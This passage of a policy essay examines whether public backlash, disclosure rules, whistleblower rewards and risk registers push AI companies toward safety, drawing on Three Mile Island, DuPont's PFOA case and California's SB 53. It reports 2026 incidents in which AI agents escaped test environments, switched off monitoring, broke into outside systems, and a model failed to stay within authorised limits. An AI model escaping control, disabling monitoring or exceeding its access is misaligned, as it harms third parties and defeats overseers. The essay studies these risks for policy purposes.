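A company gives up much less by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone. If every company waits six months, each loses six months of progress but none loses its place to a rival. Keeping that place probably matters more to companies deciding whether to slow down than their shared reputation does. In the example of five companies, sharing a reputation only triples the loss they take into account, whereas an agreement could remove most of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic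 will accept outside evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Companies do sometimes delay voluntarily. Business Today reports that OpenAI had planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had postponed the sale to address safety concerns. He may well have meant it, but investors also pay more for a company that has dealt with its safety problems. OpenAI can also keep releasing new models while it postpones a share sale, so the decision is weak evidence that it would let a competitor get ahead.

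## Whether smaller AI accidents bring backlash in time

No court or customer can make a company pay in full for a catastrophe that does more harm than the company is worth. But an AI system capable of killing a million people might well cause smaller accidents first, and if those made the public angry enough, companies would have to improve their safeguards before a catastrophe happened. This is the strongest reply to the argument about capped losses, because fear of backlash could prevent a catastrophe even if that argument is correct.

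Timely backlash depends on near misses, incidents that do little damage but show that a much worse one was possible. The public has to hear about them, take them as a warning and punish the company hard enough that it changes its behavior.

### Why a small accident can cause an outcry

The psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987) why people sometimes react strongly to an accident that hurt nobody. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an accident by the damage it would do. But when Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, two other qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences in the ratings. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity is high for those that are new, invisible or poorly understood. Nuclear reactors rated high on both qualities, while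 bicycles rated low.

A train crash can kill many people without causing much alarm beyond the victims' families, because people understand trains and know they sometimes crash. But a minor reactor accident can cause an uproar if people see it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic called this the accident's signal potential.

Reacting this way can be quite rational. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that a new technology is safe, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a 1 in 10 chance each year. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability that the technology is dangerous becomes

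(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 92%.

One accident has raised the estimate from 10% to 92%, even if nobody was hurt. Another train crash hardly changes anyone's estimate, because people already know from a century of records how often trains crash.

### Three Mile Island

Slovic's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation, and about half the reactor's core melted. Nobody died, and scientists expected few if any cancers from the small release of radiation. But the accident nearly bankrupted the plant's owner, led to much stricter regulation and turned many people against nuclear power. Regulators kept the plant's other, undamaged reactor shut for more than six years. Slovic cited one estimate that the accident cost the industry and society $500bn in total.

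The accident probably gets too much of the blame for the industry's decline. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, because building costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Still, the utilities took the accident seriously enough to found the institute that inspects their plants.

The Three Mile Island accident also followed a near miss. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the operators made a similar mistake. The reactor was running at low power, so it escaped serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Few people outside the industry heard about Davis-Besse, so there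 was no backlash to make anyone act on the memo.

The outcry over Three Mile Island did not prevent the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, because American voters and customers had no power over the people who ran Soviet reactors.

### How near misses get around the capped loss

Near misses could give a company a larger financial reason for caution than the catastrophe itself does, because they happen more often. In the earlier example of a $1.5tn company with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe, the owners' expected loss is $1.5bn and the public's is $100bn.

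Now suppose, using invented figures, that a near miss has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, ten times the chance of the catastrophe, and would cost the company $50bn in lost business. This adds $0.5bn to the owners' expected loss. If the public reacted so strongly that a near miss destroyed the company, the near miss would add $15bn, ten times as much as the catastrophe does. The owners would then bear about 16% of the expected harm instead of 1.5%.

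That would be a big improvement, but only if the precautions that prevent near misses also prevent catastrophes. A company might find it cheaper to keep its near misses secret, or to fix the faults that cause embarrassing incidents but not the more dangerous ones.

### Four incidents in 2026

Advanced AI is new and hard to understand, and some of the people building it say it could kill everyone. It should therefore have high signal potential, and several incidents in 2026 test this prediction.

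The best-known accident involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff did not find traces of it in their logs until the weekend of 18–19 July, by which time Hugging Face had reported the break-in and contacted the FBI. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

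Hugging Face noticed the attack but did not at first know where it came from, its co-founder Thomas Wolf told the BBC, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. OpenAI identified the source from its records. The FBI might have traced the attack anyway, but a smaller victim with no security team might never have found out who was responsible.

Hugging Face also had more leverage than most victims. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, travelled to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives. He publicly asked for complete records of the incident and $100m worth of computing to strengthen his community's defences (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

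Reuters' sources said that there had been earlier warning signs inside OpenAI, where the system had behaved strangely, for example by switching off monitoring. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, this was a near miss that only insiders could act on.

The three other incidents took much longer to come out. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April. An incident at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, happened in June, but the government received a report of it only in September. In September, after press reports, Google confirmed a May incident involving its Gemini model.

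| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed or confirmed it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face reported the break-in; OpenAI admitted its part | 8 days |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 3 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | A report to the Australian government | 3 months |
| Google's Gemini | May | Google, after a press report | 4 months |

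Four months is very short compared with the delay in the PFOA case. At a discount rate of 7%, a four-month delay reduces the present value of a penalty by only about 2%. But AI companies release new models every few months, so even a short delay can let a fault spread to a more capable system before outsiders hear about it.

A company may take months to discover what its own system did, so a long delay doesn't prove that it hid anything. But if the company can't detect a near miss, nobody else is likely to learn from it.

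### Pauses, an investigation and a voluntary accord

The companies did respond. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training and other work on its most capable models after a further incident. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

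Shelving a new model can be expensive, especially if a rival takes the customers, and a company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would probably not do it. The pauses are harder to judge, because two weeks is short compared with the six years that the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stood idle, and a company can use a pause for other work.

Government action was less clearly a reaction to the incidents. In September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation, though it may have made it more urgent.

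Also in September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks its promise mainly risks more backlash. That makes the accord a weak remedy for cases where backlash doesn't work.

### Customers and investors stayed

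OpenAI's sales grew after the attack on Hugging Face, though reports differ on their size. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70bn. In October, according to The Paypers, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had put its annualised revenue at $50bn and expected $70bn by the end of the year. One report may have used a forecast, or the two may have measured revenue differently. The source also said OpenAI had told investors that its growth sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI was raising money at the time, so it had reason to present its growth favourably.

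Investors were keen on Anthropic too. In early October, after all four incidents had become public, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2tn. They lowered their estimates later that month after a briefing on its finances, and again in November after technology shares fell. Even so, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, above its initial range of $70–78. The shares closed 17% higher on 19 November, their first day of trading.

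This fits the trading-partner explanation. A business that uses ChatGPT to write software loses nothing when OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, so it has little reason to switch. Some customers may even have taken the attack as evidence of how capable the models are. Many of Anthropic's new shareholders will also have no view about its safety, because they will be index funds, which buy whatever is in the index. Khaleej Times cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds will buy up to 30% of the shares offered by the end of the year.

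Without the incidents, sales might have grown faster and buyers might have offered more for Anthropic's shares. But a $50bn penalty, the invented figure in the example above, would have been hard to miss at a company with $50–70bn of annual revenue.

### The backlash against data centres

AI companies faced a huge backlash in 2026, but mainly over data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. In the American midterm elections on 3 November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

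Two days later, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% and lost $2.5tn in value. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to fears that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres, but also mentions high interest rates and doubts about whether spending on AI will pay off. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity expected in 2028.

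*Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (IBTimes UK) points out that the fall came before any new restriction. The threat of backlash alone can therefore be very costly. The fall may also have been an overreaction. The wider Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, then recovered about 1% the next day. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the investor Dan Ives as saying that the election would not end the construction boom.

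Opponents of data centres mostly worried about living near one. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo questioned 1,000 American adults in August, and 65% opposed data centres in their community. When the researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

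The opposition also began long before the summer's incidents. In November 2025, Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* described how electricity prices had helped Democrats defeat two Republican members of Georgia's utility commission. At least 75 projects worth about $130bn faced political opposition in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *US mid-terms get an AI twist*. In May, a Gallup poll cited in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* found that seven in ten people opposed data centres in their area, slightly more than in the August survey taken after the attack on Hugging Face. The pollsters may have asked different questions, so the attack could still have had a small effect, but it clearly didn't create the opposition.

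Some of the anger may still reflect a wider fear of AI. Nazzaro and Frazin note that data centres are one of the few forms of AI that people can see. They quote Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that voters' opinions of data centres were connected to their opinions of AI. Voters can refuse permission for a data centre but not for a dangerous experiment inside OpenAI, so people may give local reasons for a vote that they also mean as a vote against AI.

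Whatever the voters meant, the backlash gives companies little reason to make their models safer. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on new data centres, which would affect careful and careless AI companies alike. As with Volkswagen's fines, the penalty depends little on how many people a company's conduct endangers. Companies can also respond to the complaints without changing their models. Mollman reports that the data centre industry's lobby group responded to the elections by stressing jobs and tax revenue, and that in October Trump had suggested paying communities a "dividend".

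Restrictions on data centres might reduce the danger anyway, by slowing down every company at once. But the slowdown could be uneven, since American restrictions don't apply to companies that build elsewhere. The elections may also lead to rules on the models themselves. After the vote, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI, according to IBTimes UK.

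### Why did the companies pause?

A manager who worries about harm to the public and one who worries only about bad publicity would both stop training a system that had just attacked another company. So would an engineer who wants a product that follows instructions, or a lawyer who fears a lawsuit. The pauses therefore can't show how large a role backlash played.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly acting on internal tests instead of waiting for an accident. Concern for the public could explain the decision, but so could fear of backlash, because OpenAI had just been through a very public incident and could easily foresee the reaction to another one.

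A better test would be whether companies warn others about near misses that would otherwise stay secret, but outsiders can rarely check this. It would also help to see whether companies keep their precautions once the press loses interest.

### Catastrophes without a warning

Backlash can prevent a catastrophe only if a visible near miss comes first. Suppose near misses and catastrophes both happen at random, near misses are k times as frequent, and a fraction v of them become public. The chance that the public sees a near miss before the first catastrophe is then

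kv / (kv + 1).

| Near misses per catastrophe (k) | All become public | Half become public | One in ten becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 91% |

Nobody knows k for AI, and it probably differs between kinds of catastrophe. An AI system that attacks computers may fail in small ways many times before it does serious damage. But someone who uses a model to design a virus might succeed on the first attempt. An AI system might also behave well for as long as people could still stop it, in which case there would be no near misses.

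The formula is optimistic in counting a warning as early enough even if the catastrophe follows a week later. Public anger has to last long enough to change what companies do, which may become less likely as incidents become more common. Wolf expects attacks like the one on Hugging Face to become one of the most frequent kinds of cyberattack. If he is right, people may come to see them much as they see train crashes. On Slovic's theory, each new attack would then cause less alarm, even if the AI systems behind the attacks were becoming more dangerous.

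## Ways to make companies count the harm itself

Companies escape the consequences of harm for different reasons, so one remedy rarely addresses them all. Publishing a factory's emissions helps when nobody knows about them, but does little for neighbours whom nobody listens to. Most remedies are meant to make backlash or damages more proportionate to the harm. A few instead require the company to record the harm directly, or block the harmful activity.

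### Publishing the figures

Since 1987, American factories that release more than a set amount of a listed toxic chemical have had to report the quantity to the EPA, which publishes it in the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory names the plant behind each figure, so it helps with attribution as well as detection.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied what happened when the EPA first released the data in June 1989. Print journalists were more likely to write about a company's pollution if its figures were higher. Companies in the inventory also had negative abnormal returns, losing an average of $4.1m in share value on the first day.

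The factories were no dirtier that day than the day before, so the companies must have been avoiding some of the reaction because people didn't know about the pollution. But $4.1m is a weak deterrent when DuPont's incinerator would have cost about $19m. Investors may also have expected clean-up bills rather than angry customers. And the inventory records the amount of each chemical released, not the number of people it hurts.

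*On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found that German companies' shares also fell when a European register published their emissions, even though environmental regulation was already advanced. But the size of the reaction is hard to predict. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting American industries and found that investors' responses differed between them.

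It matters more whether companies then pollute less. The EPA claims toxic releases fell by about 43% in the inventory's first eleven years, but other environmental rules also changed in that period, and companies report their own releases. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, treats the common belief that disclosure caused the fall as a claim that still needs testing.

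Disclosure does seem to inform neighbours. The economist Nicholas Sanders found, contrary to earlier studies, that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory gave them more data. But a neighbour who learns that the air is bad may only be able to sell the house for less and move, in which case the company still pays nothing.

### Reporting AI incidents

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, but the public doesn't get to see the reports. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the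 incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names. The reports may help the government detect more incidents, but customers and journalists won't be able to use the summary to trace one to a company. The legislature exempted the reports because they could contain information that threatens public safety. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for misusing a model, but a weaker reason to withhold the developer's name.

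The law also doesn't require companies to report many near misses. They must report theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone dies or is injured. Apart from actual catastrophes, the only other incident they must report is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met that last condition, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

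Federal guidance from October 2026 covers near misses. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The guidance recommends scoring the severity of incidents, using independent auditors and, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, notifying the government. But it is voluntary, so a company that fears backlash can choose not to report an incident.

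### Rewards for whistleblowers

Many people at DuPont knew about PFOA's effects, but none of them went to the regulator. One later admitted, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." A 3M employee did report concerns, and 3M then announced that it would stop making the chemical. According to Shapira and Zingales, the Tennants' lawyer learned that PFOA existed from that announcement.

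Shapira and Zingales propose paying people to come forward. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who knows about a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% of the penalty. They would extend such lawsuits, called qui tam, to pollution, and they guess that one of DuPont's employees would have spoken up for tens of millions of dollars.

Shapira and Zingales argue that warning the boss is not enough when the company profits from the problem. A company wants to hear about theft by its staff because theft costs it money, but it has less reason to want to hear about pollution, which costs money to fix. An employee who goes outside the company can tip off a regulator or sue directly. They prefer lawsuits where the regulator may be too close to the industry.

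SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. It bars developers from punishing employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if those employees tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Protection from dismissal may also be too little to persuade an AI researcher to report a danger if they own millions of dollars' worth of the company's shares.

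### Why heavier fines can backfire

If companies rarely get caught, a legislature could raise the fines, but Shapira and Zingales object that heavier fines also give companies more reason to hide what they have done.

A heavier fine can lead a company to hide harm instead of preventing it. In an invented example, a company faces a 20% chance of a $40m fine for pollution that a $20m filter would prevent. Its expected fine is only $8m, so it doesn't buy the filter. Tripling the fine to $120m raises the expected fine to $24m, which is more than the price of the filter. But the company could instead spend $5m on secrecy, which halves its chance of getting caught. It would then expect to pay $17m ($5m plus a 10% chance of a $120m fine), so it hides the pollution. The heavier fine prevents no harm and leaves the victims half as likely to learn about it.

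A fine above $150m would still work here if the company could pay it and had no better way to hide. In practice, courts don't set penalties this carefully. When one jury had to decide how heavily to punish DuPont, the plaintiffs' only expert on the question focused on how much money the company made per minute.

### Interest on late payments

DuPont paid most of the bill for PFOA about 16 years after the first damaging information came out. Shapira and Zingales would reduce the reward for such delays by changing prejudgment interest, the interest that a court adds to damages for the time before its judgment. If a company owes damages D, discounts at a rate r, and pays after t years with interest at a rate i, the cost to it today is

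D × (1 + i)^t / (1 + r)^t.

When i equals r and the interest compounds, the company gains nothing by waiting. But courts usually award simple interest, which adds the same amount every year. At 7%, a $100m bill grows to $212m after 16 years. A company that invests the $100m at the same rate and reinvests the returns ends up with about $295m, so it gains about $83m by delaying.

Shapira and Zingales recommend awarding compound interest, perhaps at the rate the company pays on its own debt, and making it easier for victims to get. To receive interest under the law that applied to the DuPont test cases, victims had to show that they had wanted to settle and that the company had never considered settling, but a company can always claim that it did consider it.

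Interest can't make up for the whole delay, because it normally starts only when a victim has a claim, and someone who fell ill in 2005 had no claim in 1984. It also has no effect on managers who retire before the company pays.

### Forcing knowledge out

A company's own studies can become evidence against it, which gives it a reason not to do them. Some remedies aim to weaken that reason. A court can order a company to pay for medical checks on people it has exposed to a hazard, or for independent research into a product's dangers. Shapira and Zingales support such "knowledge remedies". A company gains less by avoiding a study if a court is likely to order it anyway.

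Courts can also discourage people from destroying evidence. The head of the team that raised the PFOA limit to 150 parts per billion had destroyed her notes. The judge ordered a search of her computer, and the recovered files showed that she had originally favoured a limit of 1 part per billion. A DuPont toxicologist had destroyed his notes too, so the judge ruled that the jury should assume they would have hurt the company's case. Recovering the evidence protects the public better than a fine for destroying it, because other people need the information too.

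For secret settlements, Shapira and Zingales suggest a tax on the amount paid, with exemptions for genuine privacy needs. Defenders of secrecy reply that victims can charge the company for their silence, so it pays in full anyway. But victims can charge the full amount only if they know how much the company has to hide, which is unlikely with a little-known chemical. Silence also protects other companies. Information from the Tennants' case led to lawsuits against 3M and other users of PFOA, none of which would have helped pay to keep it secret.

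A company's leaders also have to know about the harm. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, require directors to set up a system for spotting legal violations and to act on its warnings. For risks central to the business, the courts can now treat missing records as evidence against directors. After the 737 Max crashes, Boeing shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents. But in 2025 Delaware's legislature limited shareholders' access to documents, so directors may now have less to fear.

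### A separate scale for harm to the public

A company can change its risk register without waiting for better laws. It can estimate how many people an event would kill or injure, and what else people would lose, before it estimates what the event would cost the business.

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supports this approach. It covers harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment, whether or not the organisation is also harmed. *Framing AI risks*, which reproduces its categories, classes damage to reputation as harm to an organisation, separate from harm to people and harm to ecosystems.

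SB 53 is more exact, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage, so Alphabet's $100bn loss after the Bard advertisement would not count toward the $1bn threshold.

The definition is too narrow for a whole register. It covers only cases in which a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot slightly raised the suicide rate among its hundreds of millions of users, it could cause hundreds of deaths a year without causing 50 in a single incident.

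The table restates the five invented harms in terms of what people suffer. It uses the Department of Transportation's value of $13.7m for a death, and invented values of $0.7m for a serious injury and $100 for a sore throat.

| Harm | What the public suffers | Cost to the public | Rank by harm | Rank by backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to customers this year | 5 deaths, 45 serious injuries | $100m | Joint 1st | 1st |
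| Harm that surfaces in 25 years | 7 deaths, $4.1m of medical bills | $100m | Joint 1st | 4th |
| Harm spread thin | 1 million sore throats | $100m | Joint 1st | 3rd |
| Harm to people without a voice | 5 deaths, 45 serious injuries | $100m | Joint 1st | 5th |
| Embarrassing output from a chatbot | $0.1m of minor losses | $0.1m | 5th | 2nd |

The chatbot drops from second place to last. The customers and the people without a voice suffer the same injuries, so they now rank equally instead of first and last. A board that doesn't think a million sore throats are as bad as seven deaths can see the numbers and rank the deaths higher. It couldn't do that if the register showed only dollars.

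The scale also has to extend far enough, because with a top band of "more than ten deaths", a bus crash and a pandemic would get the same harm score. One solution is to make each band of likelihood and harm ten times as large as the one below, and to add the two scores instead of multiplying them.

For example, a likelihood score of 5 could mean certain, 4 a 1 in 10 chance, and 2 a 1 in 1,000 chance. A harm score of 1 could mean one death, 4 a thousand, and 7 a million. Adding the scores gives 2 + 7 = 9 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, and 4 + 4 = 8 for a 1 in 10 chance of a thousand deaths. This order is right because the expected deaths are 1,000 and 100. Multiplying the scores gives 14 and 16, which ranks the smaller danger first.

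None of this helps if the company underestimates the harm. DuPont's executives could have filled in such a scale in 1984 and written that low exposure harmed nobody. Someone who doesn't depend on the project's success needs to check the estimate.

### The front-page test

Managers sometimes use a simpler test, asking whether they would still do something if it were on the front page tomorrow. They assume the story will come out, rather than estimating how likely that is, as they would in an ordinary assessment of reputational risk. In the formula for the company's expected loss, this front-page test sets the probabilities of detection and attribution to 1 and removes the delay.

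The test raises the loss that a manager considers from $3.7m to $80m for the harm that surfaces in 25 years, and from $4.5m to $50m for the harm spread thin. A manager who applies it would pay for the $10m fix in both cases. For the people without a voice, the loss rises only from $2.3m to $5m, because full publicity doesn't help them if readers ignore the story, so the company still turns down the fix.

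The front-page test can also make a good decision look bad. A safety department that values a life at $13.7m would look callous on a front page, even if the calculation led the company to protect more people.

Immanuel Kant proposed a stricter version in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if making its guiding principle public would defeat the action's purpose. If a plan works only in secret, others must have good reason to resist it. DuPont's plan fits this description because it depended on the neighbours not knowing what was in their water.

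Kant pointed out that a plan someone could announce openly may still be unjust, because a person with overwhelming power has no need to hide their intentions. The cart maker is in a similar position with the family in the refugee camp, since it could announce its plan to sell old carts there and lose nothing. To protect the family, a manager has to ask whether the people at risk could reasonably accept the plan, rather than whether newspaper readers would object to it.

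### Who can say no?

The main objection to a separate scale is that it shows managers the harm without making the company pay for it. In the invented example, the three fixes that the company used to turn down would cost $30m in total but save it only $10.5m. A manager who cares only about profit would still refuse them after seeing the new column.

NIST acknowledges that its own framework will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives". It advises developers to stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them. But it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and there is no penalty for continuing the work.

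The company therefore needs a way to make the harm column affect decisions. One option is a rule, such as a limit on expected deaths that applies however large the profit. Another is to name a manager whose pay and career depend on the harm score instead of earnings. Chicago Booth reports that Shapira and Zingales want specific people to vouch personally for a company's policies and for what it knows. The strongest option is a veto, which DuPont's medical and legal departments lacked in 1984.

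SB 53 creates a weak rule of this kind. A developer with annual revenue above $500m must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1m per violation, down from $10m in an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic recently took in $1m of revenue about every eight minutes. Backlash over a broken public promise might cost a developer more than the penalty, but then the rule still depends on reputational risk.

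### Remedies for harm that exceeds the capped loss

Many of these remedies can't do much about a catastrophe. Disclosure, heavier fines, interest on damages and taxes on secrecy all work by raising the company's expected loss, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. Shapira and Zingales add that a company can lower this limit by paying large dividends while a case drags on. They suggest that judges restrict such payments, but that would only preserve the money available to victims.

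Incident reports and whistleblowers can do more, if the warning reaches somebody who can stop the company in time. A reward set at 15% of the penalty is badly suited to this, because there may be no penalty to share until after the catastrophe, when a reward is too late to help prevent it. A fixed payment for a well-founded warning would avoid this problem, but officials would have to judge which warnings deserved it.

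The separate scale for public harm can count all of a million deaths, whatever the company is worth. It can also change the decision if a binding rule or a veto backs it. The front-page test can likewise count harm beyond the company's value if managers ask what an informed public would accept, but not if they only estimate how much business they would lose.

A government can go further and require proof of safety before a company proceeds. Shapira and Zingales propose this for chemicals that never break down, because nobody can reverse the damage if the chemical turns out to be harmful. Companies could still use degradable chemicals until somebody showed them to be dangerous. If a company discovered that a chemical already in use never breaks down, it would have to halt production until researchers had fully studied the effects.

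Such a rule doesn't depend on how much the company can lose, but it may block useful products along with dangerous ones. It can also fail in practice. The European Union takes a more cautious approach to chemicals than the United States, but Shapira and Zingales report that the EU still needs substantial evidence to classify a chemical as persistent, and that industry lobbying tends to defeat proposed restrictions. A regulator of advanced AI would face the same pressure, and would have to decide what counts as proof that a system is safe when its developers can't fully explain it.
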